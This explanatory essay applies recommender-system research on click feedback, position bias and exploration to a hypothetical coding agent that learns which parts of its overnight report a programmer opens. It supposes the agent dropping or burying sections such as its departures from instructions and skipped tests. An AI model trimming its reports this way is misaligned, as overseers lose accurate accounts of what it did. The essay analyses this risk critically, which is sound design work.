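# What Recommender Feedback Loops Show About Agents That Learn What to Report

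## How recommenders learn from clicks, and what an adaptive agent report is

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, such as the next video, the posts in a social media feed, or the products on a shop's front page. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*). It works from its records about the person, which consist largely of past behaviour. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition that includes navigation apps that propose a route and chatbots that write text on request.

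A recommender learns what to show from people's clicks, and what it shows affects what they click next. Researchers have long studied whether this feedback loop narrows what people see. A similar loop could form when an AI agent works alone for hours and then reports to its user what it did. If the agent records which parts of the report the user reads, it can learn what to put in the next one.

### From a pool of items to a ranked list

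Most commercial recommenders follow the same few steps, which Stray and colleagues, several of them practitioners, describe in simplified form. X (formerly Twitter) has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so real numbers are available for most of these steps.

The system starts from a pool that can hold billions of items, after moderators and moderation software have removed whatever breaks the rules. A fast, rough filter cuts the pool to a set of candidates, usually a few hundred to a few thousand. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes how the image-sharing site's recommender cuts billions of images to roughly 1,000. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports about 1,700 candidates per feed in the code that X released in 2025. Some of X's candidates come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from strangers whose posts match a model of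 the user's interests. Filters then remove duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the user has already seen.

Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in each of several ways. The 2025 code makes 15 such predictions. X (2026), in the notes to a later release, lists liking, replying, reposting, clicking, enlarging a photo, lingering, tapping "not interested" and blocking the author, among others. The estimates rest on other people's behaviour as well as the user's own. *Recommended Selves* (2026) calls the calculation actuarial because most social media rankers estimate how people like the user reacted to similar posts, much as an insurer sets a driver's premium from the records of similar drivers.

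The system then turns the predictions into one score. It multiplies each predicted probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

X published weights for this formula in 2023, but its 2025 release left the working values out. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in that code, all with a default of zero, because X set the real ones elsewhere. In August 2026 X published working values again, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, went through the list. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a click on the post 0.4 and the opening of a photo or video 0.05. "Not interested" has −43.2. Here are two posts scored with those weights and with invented probabilities:

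| Predicted reaction | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 2% |
| Click | 0.4 | 20% | 10% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Score** | | **0.137** | **0.117** |

Post A wins with a reply weight of 5, the August 2026 figure. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, note that this was a cut from 13.5 in the 2023 code. If only that weight is restored to 13.5, Post B wins by 0.287 to 0.222, even though the user and the forecasts are the same. This is why Li and Gao distinguish predicting a reaction, which is a forecasting task, from setting its weight, which is the platform's judgement about what the reaction is worth.

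A user's complaint about a post has a weight of −234, which is multiplied by the chance that this viewer will complain. Antipov reports that this chance is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like, so without a large weight such a rare reaction would never affect the ranking. People on X were therefore wrong to calculate that one complaint cancels 468 likes. The weights also keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's thread on the December 2026 release, Mick puts "not interested" at −55.72 and a like at 0.708.

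Sorting by score gives a ranked list, which the system usually adjusts before showing it to anyone. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August code, describes several adjustments. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one busy account doesn't fill the screen. One little-seen post from a small account can move up to around fifteenth place. This is a form of exploration, which means showing something the system does not expect to do well in order to learn about it. Of the 50 posts that remain, 35 reach the user. These 35 are the user's exposure, meaning what the system shows them.

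As the user scrolls, the system logs their reactions, which affect later recommendations in two ways. X's ranking model takes the user's recent reactions as an input every time it builds a feed, so a burst of clicks on one subject can change the next feed without any change to the model. More slowly, engineers retrain the model on the accumulated reactions of many users. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the result as a closed circuit in which the system determines what users see and their reactions become new training data. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) adds that the system receives feedback only on the items it recommended.

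### Clicks, dwell time, skips and ratings

The recorded reactions are called engagement signals. Each one records a physical act or the lack of one.

A click records that the user opened an item. Before clicking, the user had seen only a preview, such as a headline, a thumbnail or the first lines of a post. Pinterest counts a "closeup", its term for a click on an image to see more details, as engagement.

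Dwell time records how long an item stayed on the screen, so the user only has to stop scrolling to produce it. Twitter's 2023 formula apparently left it out, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* The August 2026 weights include it at 0.004 per predicted second, by the blogger's reading. At that rate, 125 seconds of predicted dwell time add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty.

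A skip records that the system showed an item and the user went past it. Often the user does nothing that can be logged, so the system records only that it served the item.

An explicit rating records a user's judgement, given as stars, a thumbs-up, a tap on "not interested", or a survey answer. Facebook, for instance, has asked people whether individual posts were "worth their time". People can also say in a survey what they would like to see more of, which is a stated preference.

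Clicks, dwell time and skips are implicit feedback, because the platform gathers them without asking the user for a judgement. Most platforms rely mainly on these signals. The main reason, according to Stray and colleagues, is that behavioural data is many orders of magnitude more plentiful than survey answers or paid raters' labels. Surveys usually reach a tiny fraction of users, who will fill in only so many, and raters cost money. Buttons for correcting the feed add little data, since most people never use them. Companies do supplement their survey data by training a model to predict from a user's behaviour how that user would have answered, then using the prediction in place of a real answer.

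Nobody in the field claims that clicking on something means benefiting from it. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour, produced in the normal course of using a platform, that people *think* correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The strength of that correlation has to be measured, and it differs from signal to signal.

### An agent's morning report

An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. A coding agent, for example, reads files, edits them, runs the program, looks at the errors and tries again. An agent run is everything the agent does between receiving its instructions and stopping.

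The run can produce two records. The agent log automatically lists every action, including commands, edits and test results. The agent report is the account the agent writes for its user. After an overnight run, the log may have thousands of entries, but the user wants to know in two minutes how things went. The report therefore has to leave out most of the log, even if the agent has never learned anything about its reader. An omission is anything in the log that the report leaves out, and most omissions are harmless.

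Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to replace the software library that a web shop uses to take payments, and goes to bed. In the morning there is a report in eight parts. Each part arrives folded, as a heading that the programmer can click to open. The agent records which ones the programmer opens. The same programmer gives it a new job most nights, and after 20 mornings the record might look like this:

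| Part of the report | What it holds this morning | Mornings opened, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Payments go through the new library | 20 |
| Files changed | 14 files | 11 |
| Tests run | 212, all passed | 7 |
| Tests skipped | 3 refund tests, because the test server did not respond | 3 |
| Departures from instructions | Changed one line in a settings file the user had said to leave alone | 1 |
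| Assumptions | The shop sells only in euros | 2 |
| Cost | $38 | 6 |
| Next steps | Delete the old library after a week | 16 |

An adaptive report is one whose contents, order or wording change with the user's earlier reactions. Agents that learn from user reactions already exist. This one could adapt in four ways:

- It could change what it includes, and stop writing the part on departures from instructions after 19 mornings on which nobody looked at it.
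- It could change what it folds away. The result might appear already open, since the programmer always opens it. The agent would then have no more openings of that part to record, because a reader cannot open what is open.
- It could change the order, with next steps second and departures at the bottom.
- It could change the wording. "Tests skipped: 3 refund tests" and "Notes on test coverage" can stand above the same paragraph, but a reader in a hurry is probably more likely to open the first.

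A reader can open a folded part of the report with one click, but to find an omitted fact, they have to suspect that it exists and search the log.

The agent could learn in almost the same way as the recommender. The eight parts of the morning report are the candidates, and the share of mornings on which the programmer opened a part serves as its predicted probability of being opened: 100% for the result and 5% for departures. X attaches its weights to kinds of reaction, but only one kind is recorded for the morning report, so the agent's designer would have to attach weights to the parts instead. If every part has a weight of 1, the parts are ordered by how often they were opened, and departures come last. If departures have a weight of 25 and the other parts stay at 1, departures score 1.25 against 1 for the result and go to the top. Someone has to choose that weight, because it can't be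 calculated from the openings.

The agent could also learn at both speeds. Before writing, it could read a short file of what its user has opened in the past, which would change the next report but not the model. Or its developer could train the model on what many users have opened, and then the habits of all those readers would shape what each one sees.

The coding agent in the example has less feedback to learn from than most platforms do, because it knows only which parts of the morning report the programmer opens. Pinterest logs closeups, but it trains its ranking to predict whether people will save an image to their own collections, which takes more commitment than looking at it. The agent could ask the programmer to rate the report's eight parts each morning, but it would run into the same trouble as every platform that relies on surveys.

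If the agent learns from those openings, a finding about recommenders predicts what will happen to the report only where the finding's cause on the platform is also present in the report. Any system that hides items and learns from reactions lacks feedback on the hidden items, and the adaptive report is such a system. We may learn little about an agent with one reader and 20 mornings of data from a result that depends on pooling the behaviour of millions of people. X also ranks posts that other people wrote, while the coding agent writes all eight parts of the report itself, including the part on its own departures from instructions.

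## What a click, a long look or a skip says about value

Over 20 mornings, the programmer opened "next steps" 16 times and "tests skipped" three times. An agent that learns from openings would rank next steps far higher for this reader, but that ranking would treat four different things as one.

The programmer can notice a heading, feel drawn to open it immediately, want the information after thinking about what they need from the report, or benefit from reading it because they catch a bug or avoid a bad decision. These don't always go together. For example, the programmer might check the $38 cost every morning and never do anything with the number, yet feel no urge to read about three refund tests even though they would be much better off knowing that nobody ran them.

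"Opened more, therefore more valuable" is a sound inference only if all of the following hold:

1. The user noticed the headings about equally often.
2. When the user noticed a heading and left it closed, they had no use for what it covers.
3. What the user felt drawn to open is what they would want on reflection.
4. What the user wants on reflection does them good.

Each of these can fail, and research on search engines and social media gives some idea of how often the first three do.

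### Position bias

People click more on whatever is near the top. To measure this, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's "popular" feed and asked them to pick one to three posts they would like to read. Everyone shown a given feed saw the same ten posts, but the order was rotated. Moving a post from first place to somewhere between sixth and tenth cut its odds of selection by about 40%, but did not significantly change how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought it was. Only 27 of the 585 said that position had influenced them.

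This is position bias, and Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, set out the standard way to correct for it. They split a click into two steps. The user first has to see the item, which depends on where it stands, and then has to decide to click on it:

P(click) = P(seen at that position) × P(click, if seen)

A search engine can count clicks, but for ranking it needs the chance that a user clicks an item they have seen. To estimate this, it divides each click by the chance that the user saw the item. An item that people see half the time gets two points per click, and one that they see a tenth of the time gets ten. This is called inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the chance of being seen.

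Here is the correction applied to two parts of the morning report, with invented chances of being seen:

| Part | Mornings opened, of 20 | Chance that the programmer saw the heading | Weight of each opening | Corrected openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 7 | 70% | 1.43 | 10 |
| Cost | 6 | 40% | 2.5 | 15 |

The last column shows the estimated number of mornings the programmer would have opened each part if they had seen its heading every time. "Tests run" leads by one on the raw count but trails by five after the correction.

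Joachims and colleagues estimated how likely people are to see each place in the results of a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one from a random place among the first 21, then compared how often people clicked on the same article in both places. If an article gets half as many clicks in fifth place as in first, people presumably see fifth place half as often. Their lowest estimate was about 12% of the figure for first place, so a click there counts about eight times as much as a click at the top.

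In tests with simulated clicks, a ranker that ignored position bias hardly improved with more data, because every new click carried the same distortion. The corrected ranker kept improving until it came close to one trained on complete human ratings. It also did better than the uncorrected ranker when users were careless and about 60% of their clicks were on irrelevant results. The correction only requires that people be more likely to click a result they have seen if it is relevant.

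With little data, though, the uncorrected ranker did better, because dividing by a small number gives a single click a very large weight. The programmer opened "departures from instructions" once. That one opening counts as 10 if they saw the heading on 10% of mornings, and as 20 if they saw it on 5%. The second figure would mean they'd have opened it every day. Twenty mornings are too few to tell 5% from 10%. Joachims and colleagues recommend capping the weights when data is scarce, which brings back some of the bias but keeps one stray click from deciding the ranking.

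The chance that an item is seen is hard to estimate even with plenty of data. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) describes an attempt using real search logs, in which the usual methods produced estimates that did not fall steadily down the page. The researchers suspected that invalid clicks, deliberate attacks and the look of individual results had distorted the data. They used the click rate at each position instead, which gave weights rising from 1 at the top to 2.51 in tenth place. But a decent search engine puts its better results first, so click rates would fall from top to bottom even if everybody read the whole page. In the morning report, "next steps" comes last and the programmer still opens it on most mornings, so an agent that assumed attention always fades toward the end would be wrong about this reader.

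The correction also requires that every relevant item have some chance of being seen. A part that the agent has stopped writing has no such chance, so no weight can correct for its absence.

### When no click means the question was answered

Chan and colleagues also asked people why they had passed over a particular post. Eleven wrote that they had got everything they needed without clicking.

Search engineers call it good abandonment when the results page itself meets the user's need, so the user has no reason to click or rephrase the query (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009, *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*). For example, someone who types "weather New York, NY" and sees the forecast doesn't need to click. Before that paper, people in the field generally took a search without a click as a sign of failure.

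Li and colleagues at Google sampled searches from the United States, Japan and China after which the user neither clicked nor searched again for 24 hours. They judged that a perfect results page could have answered from 19% of these searches on computers in Japan to 55% on phones in the United States. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers considered only the wording of the query. When they checked the pages Google had returned for the answerable queries, 56% of those on computers and 70% of those on phones clearly or possibly contained the answer. The researchers still had to guess, because a search log does not record what the person wanted to know.

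Results pages now answer many more questions directly. The Decoder reports on a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. When an AI-written summary appeared, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1%. They ended their session on the results page in 26% of searches with a summary and 16% without one. Some of these people had their answer, but others may have given up or believed a summary that was wrong, and the click counts would be the same. The summaries may also appear for questions that need fewer clicks anyway.

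Other behaviour may fill part of the gap. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) had 60 people do five small tasks on a phone, such as converting a measurement, and asked how satisfied they were. A model using swipes, reading times and the queries themselves could tell good abandonment from bad with 75% accuracy, only a modest improvement on the 68% achieved by calling every abandoned search a failure.

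They also found no significant correlation between total time on the results page and satisfaction. In a larger set of searches rated by paid judges, satisfaction was slightly higher when people spent more time on a direct answer and slightly lower when they spent more time on ordinary search results. People linger both when they are reading something useful and when they can't find what they came for.

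Two users of the coding agent, Ines and Tom, have never opened "tests skipped". Ines needs only the heading, "Tests skipped: 3 refund tests", and runs those tests herself once the server is back. Tom reads the result at the top, sees that payments go through and closes the report. The agent has the same record for both of them, 0 openings out of 20.

The report works well for Ines but not for Tom, who needs to see the skipped tests in the first line. If the agent drops the section on skipped tests because nobody opens it, Ines loses the heading she relied on and Tom is no better informed. Correcting for position bias doesn't help, because zero openings multiplied by any weight is still zero. The agent could log whether the heading was ever on the screen, which would help if Tom never scrolled that far. It could also ask each of them once whether they knew that three tests had not run, or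 check whether anyone ran the refund tests later that day.

Counting openings can also reward a worse report. If the heading were only "Notes on test coverage", Ines would have to open the part to learn the same thing, and her count would go up.

### How more engagement can mean less welfare

A user who saw the heading and opened the part may still not have wanted what they got. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could reasonably refill it, but the guest might have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without that worry.

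Their model gives each user two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one reflective. The user goes through a series of items, such as posts. With probability *p*, an item appeals to impulse and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Until then each item is worth *v* on average, and the time that any item takes would have been worth *W* elsewhere. The expected number of items viewed, *T*, and the expected net benefit to the user, *S*, are:

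*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit that the user wanted, and the second covers what happens after they have had enough. If *S* would be negative, the reflective side keeps the user from visiting at all.

Some invented numbers, with *W* set to 1, show what follows:

| Content | *v* | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
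|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Holds the user's real interest for longer | 1.6 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Slower to get to the point | 1.2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 1.6 |

Each of the three changes lengthens visits from five items to eight. The user is better off after one change and worse off after the other two, but the platform can't tell which from the length of the visit. If the platform makes its content even slightly harder to stop watching than in the third row, the user's net benefit turns negative and the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". This would baffle the platform, because engagement had been rising until then.

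They prove that engagement can mislead in only two ways within the model. When it does, the content that maximizes engagement is either more tempting than the content that would be best for the user, or holds the user's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. They also prove that if no content is very tempting and all of it has about the same value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing the user's benefit.

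Temptation is probably the smaller worry for agent reports, since hardly anyone reads test results compulsively. Engagement seems much more likely to come from slow, padded reports. A programmer who has to open six parts to piece together what happened overnight produces more engagement than one who learns it from two sentences. The parts of a report also differ greatly in value, so the reassuring result doesn't apply.

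Kleinberg and colleagues' model is theoretical, and they do not fit it to data from real users. They also assume that the reflective side is the side whose wishes count, and that users can judge in advance what a visit will be worth to them. Still, the model suggests that a platform could learn from asking a small sample of people how satisfied they were after short and long visits. If satisfaction rises with length, engagement is a fair guide for that kind of content, and if it falls, the platform should rely on engagement less. This takes far fewer answers than ranking every item by survey would.

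### What people say when asked

There is direct evidence that what draws people's attention differs from what they want to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets at random, and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

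The tweets that Twitter's ranking chose were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings usually vary, here among the chronological tweets.) The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each. People said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower than the chronological ones.

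Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological feed, so the ranking worked by that measure. But users said it was barely better than sorting by time, and worse for politics.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they had said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's version, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the opposing side stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for therefore has its own problems. This test can't show how large they would be in practice, because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of those.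 The larger pool that X ranks for each feed might well include civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to see.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) found a starker gap in a smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute with a mock feed of eight posts and recorded which posts the participants engaged with. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave most of the coins to posts from reliable sources, but showed no preference for reliable sources in what they engaged with.

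In interviews, 20 of these people built a feed from a set of 15 posts. The researchers compared each feed with one that ranked the same posts by how much engagement they had originally received on Facebook. The hand-built feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly assembled feeds did, so people were to some extent choosing against what gets engagement.

This study does not show that a personalized feed serves its user worse than chance. Its engagement ranking was the same for everyone, and participants were building a feed for an imaginary person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, rather than for themselves. Kim and colleagues had interviewed only people who showed a gap between engagement and coins. Such people were not rare, since only four dropped out for lack of a gap, but the criterion was easy to meet. A person qualified by engaging with an unreliable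 source and giving that kind of content no more than one coin.

The two studies also differ on political mix. Milli and colleagues found that following people's stated wishes removed the other political side from their feeds. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the feeds were about as politically mixed as those ranked by engagement. One likely reason is that the studies asked different questions. People asked what they want to see may answer differently from people asked what a good feed for somebody else would contain.

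### The case for watching instead of asking

Some researchers draw the opposite lesson and trust people's behaviour over their answers. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of work emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort they took to write, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. The participants then ranked these four factors by importance.

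They said urgency mattered most. But across their 750 choices, urgency did not correlate with which emails they picked, while effort correlated strongly. Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices using different weights for the four factors. Weights based on what people had said predicted 57.7% of choices correctly, fewer than equal weights did (58.9%). Weights based on what people had chosen predicted 61.3%. The researchers conclude that such assistants should learn from what users do, such as which suggestions they accept and how often they override them, rather than from a settings page. They add that the system should show users what it has inferred about them.

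The advantage is only 3.6 percentage points. Lai and colleagues derived the behavioural weights from all 750 choices, so they apparently tested them on the same data. The main finding is still believable, since people are often poor judges of why they choose things, and it fits the Reddit experiment, where position had a large effect that almost nobody reported.

That is different from not knowing *what* they want. The "behaviour" in the email study was a considered choice between two descriptions, in answer to a direct question, so it was closer to the tweet ratings that Milli and colleagues collected than to a click made while scrolling. The study is therefore good evidence against asking people to rank their priorities in the abstract, but much weaker evidence for trusting clicks.

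The same distinction applies to the morning report. If asked to rank its eight parts, the programmer would probably put "tests skipped" near the top, because careful engineers are supposed to care about that. Lai and colleagues suspect a similar bias in their own participants, to whom "it's urgent" may have sounded more professional than "it's a chore". A question about one concrete case, such as "Did you want to know about these three refund tests?", is less open to this bias.

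### What each signal can establish

For the programmer's agent, the evidence from search and social media comes to this:

| Signal | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The heading was on the screen | The user could have noticed it | Whether they read it |
| The user opened the part | They noticed the heading and something drew them in | Whether the part was useful, or the heading just too vague |
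| The user spent a long time on it | The part stayed on the screen that long | Whether they were absorbed, confused or making coffee |
| The user did not open it | Very little, unless they saw the heading; then, that they chose not to read more at that moment | Whether the heading had told them enough |
| The user said they wanted this item | What they prefer when they stop to think about a concrete case | Whether it does them any good |
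| The user ranked their priorities | What they believe matters to them | Whether it affects what they choose |

None of these signals establishes that the user is better off. To find out, someone has to compare what happens afterwards with and without the information. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments that made this comparison for whole platforms. People who stayed off social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. An agent's developer could put skipped tests in the first line of the report on a random half of nights, then compare how many faulty refunds reach customers with and without that change. One programmer's 20 mornings would never yield enough cases, but a developer with thousands of users might get them within weeks.

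## Why a system cannot learn about what it stops showing

As long as a part stays in the morning report, the agent learns a little more each day about how often the programmer opens it. Once the agent drops the part, its estimate stops changing, even if it is badly wrong.

Suppose the agent shows every part ten times and then drops any part that the programmer has never opened. If the programmer would open a part on 20% of mornings in the long run, the chance that they leave it closed ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the report has eight such parts, and each opening is independent of the others, the chance that the agent keeps all eight is 0.893⁸, or about 40%. So there is about a 60% chance that it drops at least one part that the programmer would have gone on to use.

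The risk depends heavily on how often the programmer really opens the part:

| True opening rate | Chance of ten unopened showings in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 5% | 60% |

The programmer opened "departures from instructions" on one morning in 20. If 5% is the true rate, this rule would probably remove that part within two weeks. If the agent applies the rule to any ten mornings in a row, not just the first ten, even a part with a 20% opening rate lasts only about 42 reports on average, and the agent is certain to drop it eventually.

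After that, the agent's record for the part stays at 0 openings out of 10. Statisticians call the absent reactions "missing not at random", because whether a reaction is recorded depends on the system's own earlier choices. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), a paper about university ebook collections, borrows this idea from recommender research to explain why a library can't treat an unused book as an unwanted one, since readers may never have come across it. The paper adds that collecting more of the same usage data doesn't help. In the programmer's case, a thousand more reports without the part would leave the record at 0 out of 10.

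### Why low estimates outlast high ones

Chance can also make the agent overestimate a part's opening rate. If the programmer opens a part with a true opening rate of 5% twice in the first ten mornings, the agent will estimate the rate at 20% and keep writing the part. Over the next hundred mornings, the estimate will fall toward 5%. The agent therefore corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates.

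Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) proves that it occurs even if a learner only samples an option less often after a bad start, rather than dropping it. In Denrell's example, the option's true average value is zero, and the learner starts by trying it twice. If those two results average above zero, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after the ten further tries, but a first average of −1 only recovers to an expected −2/3 after the single one. If the results have a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.14, and the final average is negative 59% of the time.

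The learner in this example uses its data properly, taking the mean of everything it has seen. A learner that starts with the correct distribution of such values and updates by Bayes' rule has no bias on average. But Denrell proves that in the standard case most such learners still end up with too low an estimate if they sample more after a good start. The bias shrinks as samples accumulate, so an agent that folds a part away or moves it down the page will recover in time, but one that deletes the part won't.

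Theorists study the extreme case, the greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best average so far. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, recall the classic example of its failure. The algorithm first tries two options once each. If the better one fails and the worse one succeeds, the better one's average is 0 and the worse one's always stays above 0, so the algorithm never tries the better one again. With true success rates of 60% and 40%, this happens 16% of the time.

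More trials at the start reduce the risk of getting stuck but don't remove it. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) notes that the algorithm also gets stuck if all of the better option's first trials fail and at least one of the worse option's succeeds. With open rates of 20% and 10% and ten initial showings each, this has a 7% chance of happening.

The algorithm can get around the missing data if it can infer the value of a hidden option from the visible ones. For example, if it knew that the two success rates add up to 100%, it could work out from the 40% option that the other succeeds 60% of the time. Slivkins and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of possible reward patterns, the greedy algorithm reliably succeeds only when knowing a worse option's true average is enough to tell that it isn't the best. Otherwise there is some chance, possibly very small, that the algorithm keeps choosing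 a worse option forever.

Varied circumstances can also help. If an agent sees that the programmer opens anything about refunds, whichever part it appears in, it could raise its estimate for "tests skipped" on a night when the skipped tests concern refunds. It would then be using the part's content to predict, not just how often the programmer opened that part. This works only if the programmer's habits with the visible parts carry over to the hidden one, and the agent can't check that without showing the hidden part.

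### What it costs to look again

The direct remedy is exploration. Suppose the agent puts the dropped part back into one report in twenty, chosen at random, and the programmer opens it 20% of the times it appears. The chance of an opening in any given report is then 1/20 × 20%, or 1%. The next opening takes 100 reports on average, which is more than three months of nightly jobs, and there is a 37% chance of no opening in the first 100. For a part with a 5% opening rate, the average wait is 400 reports.

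A single opening also doesn't correct the estimate. By the time it happens, the agent will have shown the part about five more times, so its record will be roughly 1 opening out of 15, or 7%, which is still a third of the true rate.

Large platforms can explore more because they spread the exploration over many people. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments by Google on a short-video platform with billions of users. Google randomly split both the users and the videos into two groups, so that a video that became popular in one group could not also raise the figures for the other. In one group, the platform reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had collected enough positive reactions, it lost access to these slots and had to compete with everything else.

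The number of videos that earned more than 100 further positive reactions within a week rose by 119%, and the number that passed 10 million within three months rose by 54%. The ordinary ranking had evidently been passing over videos that huge numbers of people would like.

Users seem to benefit from exploration too, although the evidence is less direct. When Su and colleagues hid a random share of all videos from some users for four weeks, fewer of those users were active and satisfied each day, and the loss grew over time. They measured satisfaction with a model that predicts survey answers. They warn that ordinary short experiments often show no gain in engagement from exploration, or even a drop, so a company that looks only at this month's clicks would probably switch it off.

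An agent built on a language model may not explore unless its developer makes it. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models hand arithmetic questions to one of two helpers for 50 rounds. One helper was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the model received their track records before every choice. The models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5, tended to settle on one helper within the first few rounds and stay with it, often the worse one. A sensible strategy would be to test both for a while and then mostly use the better one. In larger experiments, picking helpers at random often worked better than telling models to balance testing helpers with using the best one.

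Making a model's output more random doesn't seem to help much either. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that this mainly changed how the model's behaviour looked, while the underlying strategy stayed the same. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) reports that models explore less when the options have meaningful labels, which improved results when the label was a good guide to the reward and badly hurt them when it wasn't. Every part of the morning report has a meaningful label, so a model might well assume from the start that people care about "Result" and not about "Assumptions".

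Stronger models released since GPT-5 may explore better, but it would still be safer to write the exploration into the agent's software than to rely on the model for it. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard against this loop into a desktop assistant.

### When showing something changes what people want

So far the programmer's interest in each part has been a fixed number that the agent estimates well or badly. In a second feedback loop, seeing something changes how much a person wants to see it. The two loops can look the same from outside, since both can end with a system showing a few things over and over. But in the first loop, showing a neglected item again helps correct a wrong estimate, while in the second, showing things changes the person's interest itself.

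In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues tried to distinguish echo chambers from filter bubbles. They define an echo chamber as the effect of repeated exposure to an item, or a category of items, on a user's interest, which may rise or fall. They use "filter bubble" only to mean that a recommender selects limited content to show. By these definitions, an echo chamber can form without a recommender, as when someone hears the same song every day at work and comes to love or hate it.

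In their model, μₜ(*a*) is the user's interest in item *a* at time *t*. It is positive if the user is interested and negative if not. In their simulations, the chance that the user clicks on an item is 1/(1 + *e*^−μ), which gives 50% at an interest of 0, 73% at 1 and 95% at 3. Each item has its own step size, δ(*a*). When the system shows an item, the user's interest in it rises by δ if they click and falls by δ if they don't. Interest in items that the system doesn't show stays the same.

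If an item has an interest of 1 and a δ of 0.01, the user clicks 73% of the time, and each showing adds about 0.005 to the interest on average. As interest grows, the user clicks more often and the interest grows faster. After roughly 280 showings, the chance of a click has risen to 95%. For an item that starts at −1, the chance tends to fall instead, from 27% to 5%.

To measure how far a user's interests have moved altogether, Jiang and colleagues take the distance from the starting point over all items:

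‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = √( Σₐ (μₜ(*a*) − μ₀(*a*))² )

They then define two kinds of degeneracy, each of which has to hold with probability 1:

- Weak degeneracy: lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞ as *t* → ∞. Whatever limit one names, the user's interests will at some point be further than that from where they began, though they may come back in between.
- Strong degeneracy: lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞ as *t* → ∞. Whatever limit one names, the user's interests will eventually move beyond it and stay there.
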